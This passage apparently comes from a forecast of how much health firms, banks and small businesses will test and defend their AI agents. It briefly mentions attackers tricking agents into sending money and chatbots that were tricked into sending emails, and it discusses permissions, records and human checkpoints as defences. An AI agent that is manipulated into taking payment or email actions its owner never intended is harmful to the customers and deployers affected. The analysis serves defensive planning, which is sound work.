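However, patients who get bad advice from a free chatbot may struggle to trace the harm to it or recover much in damages, and the FDA seems unlikely to intervene. Companies whose agents can prescribe will therefore probably test much more than those whose chatbots only give advice. The forecast could be wrong if advice-only companies greatly outnumber the others.

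**Banks.** Banks have a direct reason to prevent attacks because they have to refund customers, and they are used to supervision and to testing their computer systems. But there is little direct evidence about how they defend their AI, and the older interviews showed little sign of action, so the chance without a change is only just above half.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers rather than banks, has published the closest thing to current guidance. According to Claw Times, its 2026 report recommends narrow permissions, complete records, and human checkpoints before an agent acts or makes a transaction. A bank that followed this advice would be well protected against the worst losses, so it might decide that it did not need much red-teaming. The forecast would then be wrong, even though the bank had not been careless.

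How much banks spend on defences depends heavily on who bears the loss when an attacker tricks a customer's AI agent into sending money. If the law treats the payment as one the customer authorised, as it often does when a person falls for a scam, the bank may not have to refund it. Banks would then have much less reason to pay for defences.

A small organisation, such as a café with a chatbot on its website, will almost certainly accept the vendor's default settings. This is usually the right decision, except when a chatbot can do more than its owner realises, as with those that De Ceukelaire tricked into sending emails. Heaton, a technology adviser to businesses, recommends checking separately each action a chatbot can take, which costs a small business almost nothing.

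Few small businesses will do even that without prompting, so the vendor matters more than the deployer. If a large chatbot platform turned off risky actions by default, or refused to host untested bots as Amazon now refuses unapproved toys, thousands of small organisations would be safer without making any decisions about security. The forecast counts these organisations as having tested their chatbots only if they have seen the results, so they could be much better protected in 2028 than the 6% figure suggests.
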